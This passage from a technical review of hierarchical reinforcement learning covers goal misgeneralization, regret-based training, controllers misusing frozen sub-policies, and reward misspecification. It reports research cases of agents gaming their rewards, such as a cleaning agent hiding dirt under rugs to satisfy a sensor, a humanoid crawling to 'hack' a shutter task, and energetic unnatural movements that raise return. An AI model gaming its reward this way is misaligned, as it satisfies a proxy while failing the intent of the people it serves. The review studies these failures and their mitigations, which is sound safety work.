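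But these techniques only fill in missing sub-policies or subgoals for states the robot has already visited. They cannot add examples of an occupied bay under a green lamp if the robot has never encountered one. A relabelled run also keeps whatever correlation held when the robot recorded it.

### States that random exploration almost never reaches

Informative states can be rare because reaching them takes a long series of particular actions. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* gives an example in which the agent has two actions. From the start, one action leads directly to a rewarding state, C. The other leads into a chain of n states, and the agent must choose it at every step to reach another rewarding state, B. A single wrong action sends the agent back to the start.

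A model then has to predict the reward from two features. The first, which is the intended one, is present in both B and C but is noisy, failing to appear with probability p. The second is always present in C and never in B. In C the second feature predicts the reward perfectly, and only visits to B show that it is unreliable. A policy that acts at random ends up in B with a probability of the order of 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for a chain of 10 and one in a million for a chain of 20. For long chains, the model with the lowest error on these data therefore relies on the second feature. The noisier the intended feature is, the more visits to B the learner needs in order to favour it. Without noise, a single visit would be enough.

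The paper's experiments show the same effect in small grid worlds where food restores health and keys open chests. On two maps, the agent usually picked up a key before it reached the food, and the causal model fitted to the data included a false link from holding a key to better health. Policies that acted at random or pursued the ordinary reward almost never produced the data needed to correct this, in which the agent eats without holding a key. When the experimenters rewarded the agent for finding situations that the model predicted badly, it opened a chest, lost the key and then ate, and the model was correct more often. These results are about the causal model, and extending them to a controller's selection rule is an inference.

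Sub-policies can shorten such a chain. If reaching B takes 20 correct actions in a row, and each sub-policy repeats one action five times, a controller that chooses at random needs only four correct choices and gets there in one attempt out of 16. The benefit depends on where the sub-policies lead. In the four-room experiment of Sutton and colleagues, none led to the middle of a room.

### Coverage that shrinks during training

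Even an informative state that appeared often in early training can stop appearing later. Policy confounding develops as an agent settles into fixed routes, and Suau and colleagues tracked it over time in their maze, with and without the patch of ice. Agents trained with PPO at first improved in both versions. Once they committed to particular routes, their return fell in the altered maze but stayed high in the original, so an engineer could not have detected the problem from the training curve alone.

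A second algorithm, DQN, avoided the decline when its replay buffer was large. DQN learns from this buffer, which stores past experiences, including those collected under earlier policies. It kept performing well in both mazes when the buffer held 100,000 experiences, but its performance declined as PPO's had when the buffer held only the latest 10,000, because the newest and most uniform routes soon filled it.

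Random actions also helped. DQN with the small buffer coped with the altered maze if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random, and PPO coped when the experimenters replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Random actions were not enough in a different task, in which the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. The trained agent acted as if being near the door meant that it already had the key. Because it always started next to the key, random steps probably too rarely led it to the door without the key. Too much randomness also changes which policy is best, and it may be dangerous on a physical machine.

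All three environments were small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to realistic ones. The advice to keep old data is also harder to apply to a controller, because a record of what happened after an old choice stays valid only if the sub-policies are frozen. With joint training, a large buffer improves coverage but makes the data less accurate. This follows from how the two levels interact, and the maze experiments did not test it.

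### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization vary coverage directly, though only for single policies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* starts with a formal definition, meant to separate an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has simply broken down. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ (tau), the sequence of states and actions in a run:

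p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum, over possible reward functions R, gives the probability of the trajectory if an agent pursuing some reward produced it, where η(R) is the prior weight of each reward. The second sum is over fixed policies d, which the paper calls devices and which need not pursue anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation fits its trajectories better than the device explanation.

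In a small grid world, the researchers could calculate both quantities, which they expressed as negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better fit. A policy that went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so it counted as goal-directed. A policy that got stuck when its starting position changed scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so it counted as a device. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

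Applying this test to a two-level system would take extra care, because competent sub-policies make each stretch of the trajectory look purposeful even if the controller chooses among them at random. It would probably be better to test the sequence of chosen sub-policies than the primitive actions, though none of the experiments did this.

In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The levels varied in obstacles and layout, so the agent learned to handle unfamiliar terrain, but reaching the coin always coincided with reaching the end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin in random places for the test, the agent generally ran past it.

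They then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in as little as 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in a larger share reduced it further. Those few levels helped because they included states where the two goals call for different actions, which the thousands of new obstacle courses with the coin at the end did not.

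In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic experiment and added a baseline. Their standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that kept moving or jumping to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits, rather than from any attempt to reach the coin.

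The researchers' remedy, a proprietary method from the company where two of them work, raised the figure to 71.70%. The agent first explored 50 test levels without reward. The method then proposed two reward functions, a person picked the right one, and the agent trained on it in the new levels. The method therefore didn't need rewards from the states that distinguish the two functions, but it still needed observations of them.

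A maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives less reason to expect that a little variety in training will be enough. A mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training, and in the test it went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The experimenters then placed the training cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. Performance improved, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. When the cheese is two squares from the corner, going to the corner is wrong but still brings the mouse most of the way to the cheese.

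The keys-and-chests environment comes closest to a controller's problem, because the agent had to divide its time between two activities. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so fetching another key was nearly always useful. The test reversed this ratio, so the agent needed only half the keys, but it often collected all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

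A controller might have one sub-policy that fetches a key and another that opens a chest. With the same training, it would never encounter states with plenty of keys in hand and few chests left, where "fetch while keys remain" and "fetch only as many as you need" lead to different choices. It could plausibly learn the first rule, even if both sub-policies worked perfectly. This is an inference from the single-policy result.

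### What fills the gap

When training leaves a choice open, the agent's choice depends on the network and on the order in which it learned. In another maze from the same paper, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference must have come from how the network and the training algorithm pick up features.

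In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained agents in small mazes to reach one object of a fixed shape and colour, then trained some of the agents on a second object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

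The choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. About 90% of these predictions were correct. The training reward did not require this consistency. An agent can therefore look sensible in a state that its training never covered, so the absence of erratic behaviour is not evidence of adequate coverage.

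In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the earlier agent had favoured colour. The results are compatible, since the objects and networks differed, but together they make it risky to predict which feature a new controller will rely on.

Agents that trained on a second goal also continued to favour features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the new feature much less than they would have otherwise. The researchers explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises this sum only up to a certain level. When a familiar feature already provides most of that value, training adds little to the value of the new one. With the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model predicted their choices better than the alternatives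 the researchers tried. It could also predict the choices of agents trained in two stages when fitted only to agents trained in one.

If controllers behave like single policies, cases that distinguish the intended choice of sub-policy from an unintended one will teach them less late in training than at the start. Restarting the controller from scratch for each task, as Frans and colleagues did, would remove this particular obstacle. The evidence on single policies is limited to one network design, one algorithm and one random seed per agent.

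### Training on the worst case

One way to make up for rare telling states is to change what training tries to achieve. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare two objectives. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, where a level is one particular configuration of the environment. The alternative minimises the worst-case *regret*, which is the shortfall from the best return that any policy could achieve in the same level:

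G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ (theta) is the level, V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. If we treat each combination of lamp and bay as a level, the robot's options compare as follows.

| Rule | Average return in training | Lowest return in any level | Largest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp rule | 5.8 | −12 | 16 |
| Always wait | 4 | 4 | 4 |
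| Camera rule | 5.96 | 4 | 0 |

The lamp rule and the camera rule have nearly the same average return. Regret separates them clearly because a level's rarity no longer shrinks the difference. The lowest return is less useful, since it cannot distinguish the camera rule from waiting every time. No rule can earn more than 4 when the bay is occupied, so the lowest return comes from that level and hides differences on the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise found that training to maximize worst-case return can lead to goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little return under any policy.

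Their two theorems make the contrast precise. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a share α (alpha) of training levels and a share β (beta) of the levels in use are telling. In each telling level, some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal loses more than C of the intended return. Training may stop at any policy within ε (epsilon) of the best. The first theorem states that if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal and loses more than βC in use. Such a policy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each telling one, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore within ε.

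Under the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has an average return within ε of the best possible on any mix of the same levels. If the observations identify the level, a policy could in principle act optimally in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. Average regret on any mix cannot exceed worst-case regret, so it is at most ε. If the observations leave out something relevant, as when the robot's camera does not show whether the bay is empty, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid.

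Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with single policies in three grid worlds. In the first, cheese usually lay in one corner of a maze. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, between one in 100,000 and one in ten. They also included runs with no such levels and runs with only such levels.

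With ordinary training, the agents misgeneralized in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels were telling. The threshold was about 1% in the dish maze and 2% in CoinRun, so no single percentage fits all tasks. The telling case in the robot example, at 1%, would be at or below each of these thresholds, though thresholds from grid worlds may not apply to controllers.

In the regret-based methods, an automatic adversary chooses the training levels. One method keeps a list of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them again. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to those levels. Both usually trained on telling levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly with 1% telling levels in that mix, where ordinary training had failed. When ACCEL had the exact regret,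 which the researchers computed by solving each level with a separate algorithm, it generalized correctly in every environment and at every share of telling levels above zero.

The methods failed when the adversary could not find or create telling levels. An adversary that can only repeat levels it has already drawn may never find a telling level if they are extremely rare, and cannot if there are none. ACCEL had the same difficulty in the main experiments because its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a telling one. When the researchers allowed edits that did this, ACCEL could prevent the fault even with no telling levels in the original mix.

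A poor estimate of regret caused a different failure. In practice nobody knows the best possible return in each level, so the researchers also tried using the highest return the agent had ever obtained there. In keys and chests, an agent rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests, so the estimate is too low and the level seems to offer little room for improvement. The adversary therefore neglected the levels it should have chosen, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

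These experiments did not address how to estimate regret for a controller with frozen sub-policies. If the adversary measures regret against the best sequence of primitive actions, it will favour levels that no available sub-policy can handle, and the controller will learn little from them. The adversary would have to measure regret against the best choice among the existing sub-policies. The designer must also be able to create levels that reveal the fault and reward behaviour in them correctly, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume.

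### Making up the missing states

Another approach is to generate data that the environment does not provide. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) considers environments that depend on adjustable quantities, called the context. Its method approximates how the dynamics and the reward change when the context moves slightly away from a training value, then uses this to generate data for nearby contexts. This suits a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the weight of the robot's load. It is less likely to help with an occupied bay under a green lamp, because small changes to an empty bay do not produce an occupied one.

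A system can also check its choices before acting on them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose their own targets and then pursue them, much as a controller issues subgoals. A separate estimator predicts whether and how the agent can reach each target. According to the paper, an estimator that rejects bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization, because the agent is less likely to pursue a target that makes no sense in its present situation. The estimator must also be trained on a wide range of states, since it has to predict what the agent can do in unfamiliar conditions. Checking whether a target is reachable also doesn't rule out reachable targets that are wrong to choose, such as surplus keys in a maze with few chests.

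## How a controller misuses sub-policies that work as designed

A sub-policy can work in every condition its designer tested and still produce unintended behavior when a controller decides when to run it. The controller may start the sub-policy in states it was not trained on, pass it a code or subgoal outside its training range, or put it in a sequence whose overall effect nobody wanted. More data will not always prevent this, because reward earned through misuse raises the controller's estimates like any other reward.

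### Starting a sub-policy too early

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 when a box lands on a conveyor belt. It has two frozen sub-policies. DRIVE brings the robot to the shelf in eight steps, and PICK lifts a box onto the belt in four. The designers trained PICK only with the box within reach, but they did not enforce this as an initiation set, so the controller can start PICK anywhere.

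The intended sequence brings the reward on the twelfth step, which makes it worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, with γ = 0.9. If PICK starts too far from the shelf, the arm sweeps forward at full stretch and sometimes knocks a box onto the belt on the tenth step, which is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If a miss ends the episode without reward, starting PICK from too far away has the higher expected return when the sweep succeeds more than 81% of the time.

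If the sweep succeeds less than 81% of the time, a controller that still starts PICK too early loses reward by doing so, and more training or exploration should correct it. Above 81%, starting early earns the most reward, so more training will reinforce it, and the designer has to enforce the initiation set or change the reward. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by starting each sub-policy many times from the same state, letting the controller continue as usual afterwards, and comparing the average returns.

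A defective sub-policy can confuse this comparison. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the upper level may learn "strange compensating behavior" if the lower level cannot reliably carry out its subgoals. It recommends measuring the success of each low-level skill separately before blaming the upper level. For example, if a walking sub-policy always stops a fifth short of its subgoal, the controller may learn to set a subgoal 12.5 metres away whenever the robot needs to travel 10. The return is fine, but the subgoals no longer indicate where the robot is going. If someone repairs the sub-policy, the robot will overshoot by 2.5 metres until the controller is retrained.

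### Training a reusable sub-policy in ASE

Designers can also train a sub-policy to cope with more starting states. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this in *ASE* (adversarial skill embeddings) for a simulated humanoid with a sword and shield. The system is older, but its designers explain unusually clearly how a controller could misuse a competent sub-policy and what they did about it.

Training has two stages. In the first, a single sub-policy learns to turn a code, z, into movement. Its examples are 187 clips of human motion, about 30 minutes in total. A network called the discriminator learns to distinguish movements in the clips from those of the simulated character, and another network, the encoder, learns to infer the code from the movement. At each step, the sub-policy receives the reward

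r = −log(1 − D(s, s′)) + β log q(z | s, s′)

Here D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the move from state s to state s′ came from the clips, and q is the probability density that the encoder assigns to the code used. The first term favours natural-looking movement, and the second, weighted by β, favours codes that produce recognisably different behaviours. This stage used more than 10 billion samples, or about ten years of simulated time.

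In the second stage, several tasks use the same sub-policy, each with its own controller. One task is to knock over a target with the sword. The controller chooses a code six times a second, and the sub-policy sets joint targets 30 times a second, or five times per code.

To widen the range of starting states, the researchers began 10% of the first-stage episodes with the character in a random fallen pose. The sub-policy learned to get up, although none of the clips showed anyone doing so. It recovered from every fall in 500 trials with random pushes, taking 0.31 seconds on average and 4.1 seconds at most. Controllers for new tasks could then use this ability without any training on falls. But some recoveries involved overly energetic spins and flips, so a sub-policy that succeeds from unusual states may still do so in ways the designer dislikes.

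### Codes outside the training range

The controller can also choose codes that the sub-policy never received in training. Designers often generate training codes by drawing each number from a standard Gaussian distribution. These codes have no maximum length, but very long ones are rare. A code of 64 numbers, for example, usually has a length of about 8 and almost never exceeds 11.

A learned controller does not have to follow this distribution. If longer codes bring more reward on a task, its updates can keep increasing their length, perhaps to 24. The sub-policy was never trained on codes that long, and the discriminator has never scored the movements they produce. Peng and colleagues give this risk of unnatural motion as a reason to avoid an unbounded code space.

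They placed all the codes on a sphere instead. During the first stage, the system draws a Gaussian vector and divides it by its length, so that every code has length 1. The controller can output a vector z̄ of any length, but the system treats it in the same way:

z = z̄ / ‖z̄‖

Only the direction of the vector reaches the sub-policy, and the first stage samples all directions equally.

The arrangement also helps the controller explore. At first its average output is close to zero, so small random variations can turn it in any direction and produce a wide range of behaviours. As training moves the average away from zero, the same variations change the direction less, and the controller concentrates on the behaviours that earn more reward. When the researchers instead applied random variation directly to the joint commands, the character often fell over after a few steps.

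The sphere keeps each code within the training range, but a code can still be unsuitable for the character's current state. The sphere also doesn't limit how abruptly the controller can switch codes.

### Acceptable parts, unacceptable sequences

A controller with eight sub-policies and five choices per episode can produce 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences. Testing each sub-policy alone takes eight runs, and testing every ordered pair takes another 64. At one minute per run, testing all the five-choice sequences from a single starting state would take almost 23 days. Running many simulators in parallel could make this practical, but with ten choices the number of sequences exceeds a billion.

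Some faults appear as soon as two sub-policies run in succession. A delivery robot might have one sub-policy that opens a fire door and another that sets down a parcel, each of which passes its own tests. If the robot runs them in that order, the parcel may hold the fire door open and save the robot time on its next trip. Other faults appear only in longer sequences, such as three fast turns that shift a load any two would leave in place.

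Testing a random sample of sequences is likely to reveal unacceptable ones only if they are common. If one sequence in 1,000 is unacceptable, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The share of unacceptable sequences is also a poor guide to how often the system will produce one, because the trained controller doesn't choose at random. If an unacceptable sequence brings the highest return, the controller may run it in every episode.

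ASE trained its sub-policy to move the character naturally for any code, but the controller could change the code drastically from one decision to the next. The character then kept switching skills, and its movements became jittery.

The sub-policy had some practice at switching in the first stage, when the system replaced its code with a new random one every several steps. To test switching, Peng and colleagues gave it one random code for 150 to 200 steps and then a second one, and found the clip that most closely matched the motion under each code. Over about 1,000 runs, they observed about 10% of all possible transitions between clips. With so few runs, some feasible transitions may not have come up. The test also did not cover the rapid switching that causes jitter, because it held the first code for at least five seconds, while a controller can change the code every sixth of a second.

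The researchers' remedy was to reuse the discriminator from the first stage, with its parameters fixed, to give the controller a style reward:

r = 0.9 × task reward − 0.1 × log(1 − D(s, s′))

The character tended to jitter and make other unnecessary movements without the style reward, and moved much more smoothly with it. But the comparison was a video, so it can't be used to tell whether jitter had earned more task reward or was just a by-product of poor control.

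The style reward discourages unnatural movement but doesn't prevent it. If jitter lowers D from 0.5 to 0.1, the style part of the reward falls by about 0.06 per step. Jitter still increases the total reward if it raises the task reward by more than about 0.065.

### Evidence that a frozen sub-policy can help

Earlier work found that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often exploit it by finding unnatural movements that it scores highly. Peng and colleagues report that ASE "largely eliminated" this problem because the sub-policy restricted what the character could do. They don't count the exploits, but they also trained single policies from scratch on the same tasks, and those results are consistent with this claim. The returns below range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over three models, with 4,096 episodes each.

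| Task | Single policy from scratch | ASE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with the sword tip | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Move at a set speed | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Walk one way while facing another | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Go to a location | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Knock over a target | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The single policies scored higher on four of the five tasks, often by moving unnaturally. To reach a location, for example, they used highly energetic, erratic movements that got the character there sooner. These movements raised the return against the designers' intent, and no controller was involved. In these tasks, the two-level system earned less return but moved more naturally. A hierarchy therefore doesn't necessarily make unintended behaviour more likely. A good frozen sub-policy can block exploits that a single policy would find, although the controller can still misuse the behaviours that remain.

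*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) keeps the spherical codes from this design but leaves out the controller's style reward "for simplicity". The paper thus treats the spherical codes as the essential part, but this choice alone does not show that the style reward is unnecessary.

*Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) uses a search instead of a learned controller to command a frozen sub-policy, BFM-Zero. BFM-Zero turns codes on a sphere into targets for a humanoid's 29 joints, and it had never trained with objects. In one task, the humanoid had to lift a shutter, pass underneath and stand up on the far side. The search simulated many candidate commands, kept the best and generated new candidates around them.

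The humanoid never lifted the shutter when the search could change only the codes. When the search could also add corrections directly to the joint commands, the humanoid got across by crawling on its torso, which the researchers describe as hacking the task. Their method first proposes a change to the joint commands, then calculates a change of code that should approximately produce it, so the frozen sub-policy still generates every movement. With this method, the humanoid lifted the shutter, crossed on its feet and stood up.

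Like the ASE results, this suggests that a frozen sub-policy can prevent some undesirable shortcuts. It also shows that running a sub-policy outside its training conditions can be useful, since the aim was to obtain behaviours that BFM-Zero had never practised. But the researchers still had to specify the tasks carefully, inspecting the runs and revising any task definitions that allowed unintended outcomes. A learned controller might also find shortcuts that this search did not.

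### Subgoals that the sub-policy cannot reach

If a controller chooses subgoals instead of codes, it may pick one that the sub-policy cannot reach, such as one that is too far away or behind an obstacle. Relabelling, which helps sub-policies learn from failed runs, can hide this mistake from the controller.

*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains why a controller keeps choosing subgoals the robot cannot reach. Suppose the controller sets a subgoal behind a wall and the robot stops at the wall. Relabelling records the run as a series of successes, so the failure does not count against that subgoal and the controller keeps choosing it. Attempts at the same subgoal can also end in very different places, which makes its value harder to learn. The wasted decisions often prevent the agent from completing long tasks, so this behaviour is incompetence rather than a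 way of gaining reward.

The method proposed by Hwang and colleagues stops relabelling the controller's failures as successes. It plans a route of waypoints to each subgoal and records the outcome in one of these ways:

- If the robot reaches the subgoal, the controller receives the full reward collected on the way and the episode continues.
- If the robot fails, the chosen subgoal receives a return of zero and the episode ends, so the controller also loses any later reward.
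- If the robot reached at least one waypoint before failing, an additional record gives the last such waypoint credit for the reward collected up to that point.

In a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the controller gradually stopped choosing subgoals in unreachable areas. The method also learned faster and succeeded more often than earlier methods across a range of long tasks. However, treating failure harshly can make the controller explore too little. The method therefore includes a separate exploration policy, which picks the final goal, the controller's current best subgoal and a little-visited area equally often.

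Another approach is to test subgoals before using them as training examples. *CRISP* (Singh and Namboodiri, 2026) starts with expert demonstrations and has the current sub-policy try to reach each recorded state in turn. When the sub-policy fails to reach one within a fixed number of steps, *CRISP* keeps the previous state as a subgoal and repeats the process from there. The controller learns to produce similar subgoals while still learning from task reward. *CRISP* repeats the test periodically, so the subgoals can become more distant as the sub-policy improves.

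Singh and Namboodiri report success rates more than 40% higher than those of the methods they compared against, across six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. One of those methods penalised the controller whenever the sub-policy missed its subgoal, so the advantage came from more than discouraging failure. The test requires a simulator that can reset to any state in the demonstrations. Physical robots can rarely be reset this way, although the trained policies did transfer to real robots.

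A less demanding measure compares the distance to the subgoal at the end of a run with the distance at the start. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, define

R = final distance to the subgoal / initial distance to the subgoal

The method scores each run by dividing the final distance to the subgoal by the starting distance, so a lower score is better. A run that reduces the distance from 10 to 3 scores 0.3, while one that reduces it from 5 to 2 scores 0.4. The method adds this ratio as a penalty when it updates the controller's choices, but leaves it out of the value estimates, which reflect only the environment's reward. The sub-policy receives the same penalty, so both levels are trained to reduce the ratio. The weight on the controller's penalty matters, because a controller that only minimised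 the ratio could favour easy subgoals over useful ones.

*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly replaces a distant goal with a closer one until it estimates that the sub-policy can reach it. The method builds on the idea of choosing a midpoint that keeps the longer of the two legs as short as possible. If a goal is 40 steps away and the sub-policy can reach goals up to 10 steps away, two ideal halvings would bring the subgoal within range.

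*S3* (Jerath, 2026) instead rewards the controller for choosing subgoals whose outcomes a model can predict with little uncertainty. The model predicts several steps at a time to match the controller's slower decisions. In long tasks with changing conditions, the controller chose less risky subgoals and outperformed leading hierarchical methods. But a predictable subgoal is not necessarily a correct one, because a controller that has taken the same unintended shortcut thousands of times can predict its outcome very well.

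### Overestimated choices in recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot collect more, which makes the controller's errors harder to correct. Suppose eight sub-policies are each worth 4 in some state, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 5.4 on average. A controller that could collect new experience would try that sub-policy, receive about 4 and lower its estimate. An offline controller cannot try it, and its update passes the excess value back to the estimates for earlier decisions. The controller therefore chooses sub-policies that bring less reward than it estimated, which is an estimation error and not a successful exploit.

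*Latent Plans for Task-Agnostic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Rosete-Beas, Mees and colleagues, 2022) reports a related problem in a two-level system for a robot arm. The simulated experiments used six hours of recordings of people freely moving objects with the arm. The sub-policy learned to reproduce short stretches of this behaviour from codes. The controller then learned which codes would lead to the scene in a goal image.

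The recordings did not include goals, so the method relabelled states the arm later reached as goals. Every goal in these examples was achievable, so the controller underestimated the distance to unreachable ones. To correct this, the researchers added negative goals, in which the arm was in a similar position but the objects were arranged differently. A transition that failed to produce the right arrangement earned no reward, even if the arm ended in the right place. They also used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of choices that the data do not cover.

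In a test of 500 chains of five tasks, the full system completed 2.7 tasks per chain on average, compared with 2.02 without negative goals. The difference was much larger when the goal image showed the finished task with the arm somewhere else. In that case, the system turned on a light bulb in 94% of attempts with negative goals and 9% without them, and opened a drawer in 87% and 37%. According to Rosete-Beas and colleagues, negative goals helped the system reproduce the whole scene instead of just the arm's final position. Success rates rarely show a two-level system's reliance on an unintended correlation this clearly.

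Raising the share of negative goals to half of the examples lowered the average to 1.05 tasks per chain, because the controller had too few examples of useful behaviour. A single policy with conservative Q-learning and negative goals averaged only 0.9 tasks, so these remedies were not enough without the hierarchy.

A larger dataset may not solve the problem either. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard offline methods on up to one billion recorded steps per environment. They chose data with good coverage and removed test goals that might require behaviour outside it, but none of the methods solved all the tasks. One reason is that each value estimate depends on a later estimate, so errors accumulate over long tasks. The experiments that isolated this effect used single policies.

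This gives hierarchies an advantage, since a controller that makes fewer decisions also passes its values back through fewer updates. Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, expresses this as an upper bound on the error. If a task lasts T steps, the controller chooses every c steps, and each update adds at most ε_H of error at the upper level and ε_L at the lower level, then

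total error ≤ (T/c) ε_H + c ε_L

If a task lasts 1,000 steps, the controller chooses a subgoal every 25 steps, and both levels have the same maximum error ε, the bound is 40ε + 25ε = 65ε. A single policy that updates at every step has a bound of 1,000ε. Jawaid's method also lets the sub-policy output several actions at once. If it outputs five at a time, the lower level needs five updates per subgoal, and the bound falls to 45ε. The calculation ignores interactions between the levels and how neural networks spread errors, and Jawaid presents it as an aid to intuition, not a guarantee for the trained system.

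Both of these studies also keep the controller's subgoals close to the recorded data. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, generates candidate subgoals by imitating the data and selects among them by estimated value. It generally reached the best final performance of the methods they tested. Jawaid trains the controller to reproduce subgoals from the recordings, with more weight on those that led to more valuable states. This method had the best overall score of those compared on nine tasks from OGBench, a set of offline benchmarks, and its largest gains were in long navigation tasks.

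A controller that stays near the data is less likely to choose something that only looks valuable because nobody has tried it, but it also preserves the habits of whoever produced the recordings. If the operators of a delivery robot always drove through the loading bay when the lamp was green, the controller has no recorded alternative to learn from.

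## When the reward leaves out part of the intent

If the reward omits something the designer cares about, a controller can make choices the designer did not want even when it has trained on every relevant state and starts each sub-policy only in states where that sub-policy works. This problem, called reward misspecification, differs from the one in the coin and cheese experiments, where the reward was correct but the agents generalized wrongly.

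*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall. Nobody can list every such possibility, so in practice designers train on incomplete rewards.

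### What makes a reward hackable

Researchers often call the training reward a *proxy*, because it stands in for a *true reward* that would measure everything the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

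where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a combination with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which has a true return of 2.

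A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences in value. Suppose it gives 1 point for each room cleaned, while the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. This pair of rewards is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5. As a rough guide, Skalse and colleagues suggest leaving out details only if together they matter less than any single detail that remains.

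Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a single policy on a proxy reward that it could exploit, in a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The proxy counted the squares where a cheap sensor detected no dirt, while the true reward counted the loads of dirt the agent delivered to a bin. The trained agent covered two of the dirty squares with rugs, scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy, and delivered no dirt to the bin.

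Osei then penalised covering dirt and ending an episode with an undelivered load. The new agent again scored 23 on the proxy, but it used no rugs and delivered two loads. The penalty may not fully explain the change, because this agent also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of genuine deliveries. Both agents used the same fixed layout, and the designer had to know about the exploits to penalise them.

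### When the controller chooses at random

Whether two rewards are hackable depends on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues start from the fact that the return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F is the expected number of times that policy π does so, with later occasions discounted. If every stochastic policy is available, a learner can shift these counts slightly in many directions. Some shift will raise the return under one reward and lower it under another, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same result holds among only the policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

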